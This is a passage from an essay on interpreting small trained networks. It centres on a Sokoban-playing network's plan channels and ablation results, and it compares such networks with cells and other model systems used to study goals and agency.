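Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. It has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and they identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In one of these, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. The network's weights extend each route one square at a time from both ends. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes compete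 on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

To check their labels, they wiped what the 59 plan channels had stored from one update to the next, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger drop wasn't only due to wiping more channels. They also used their findings to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large.

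The network's goal is less obvious than its training suggests. It lost 0.1 points for every move during training, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of a plan's length in the plan channels. The network usually takes short routes because they join up first, and by exploiting this the researchers made it take the longer of two routes. As with *Physarum*, an observer could easily credit the system with comparing lengths.

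### Whether networks escape the trade-off

Small networks come closer than cells to being simple both as mechanisms and as agents. The Sokoban network forms plans, drops bad ones and acts on the rest, which nobody has shown in an amoeba. Researchers can read every number in it, repeat any moment exactly and change one thing at a time. The weights that extend its planned routes encode where a push will leave a box, which is at least part of a world model, although Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee a world model in a system with one goal.

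But training, like evolution, doesn't select for mechanisms that people can read. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. Their network was also easier to read than most, because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so a plan inside it looks like a route drawn on the board. And researchers knew which kinds of plan to look for, like the observer who recognises addition because she already knows what it is.

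Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide some evidence of how hard it is to interpret such a network. They gave teams of AI research agents, which had no web access, a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper. The teams were best at finding what the network represents and worse at explaining how it uses those representations, and they missed that it plans from both ends. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying AI models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings, so memory can't account for most of the result.

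The methods do carry over to some other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied Bush and colleagues' probes to new Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. Both networks carry their plans from one move to the next, so the smaller one can finish its plan after it starts moving. All of these results come from Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

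A version of Webb's objection to invented animals applies to the language models that AI safety researchers call model organisms, which they train to have a behaviour they want to study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of how realistic these models are correlate with the results of tools for inspecting them. This is a reason to doubt that tools that work on a convenient network will also work on the systems people use, though the correlation doesn't prove that realism makes the difference.

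With living cells included, the comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Model | Can researchers read its insides? | Do they know its goal? | How agent-like is it? | Can they check results against nature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living cell | In part; *E. coli*'s steering quite well | No, several goals fit | Steers and adapts; no known planning | Yes, directly |
| Invented animal | Yes, if it is small | They know what they built or selected it for | Usually no more than a cell | Only by finding a real animal that works the same way |
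| Pattern in the Game of Life | Every cell is visible, but a huge pattern could be hard to follow | Yes, if they designed it | Potentially very, but the hard part is building one | No, and its physics differs from ours |
| Idealised agent | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | Extremely, but it has no body and no limits | Only as a standard to measure real agents by |
| Small trained network | Every number, but not what every number does | They know the training reward, but must discover what the network learned | Plans, within one game | Against other networks more easily than against organisms |

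Researchers could also test a new method for finding a system's goals on a Sokoban network before applying it to a bacterium. They know the network's training reward and can edit its plans to check the method's answer. A method that failed on the network would probably also fail on *E. coli*. Success would be less conclusive, because the network's internal values correspond to squares on the board, which makes them easier to interpret than a bacterium's chemistry.
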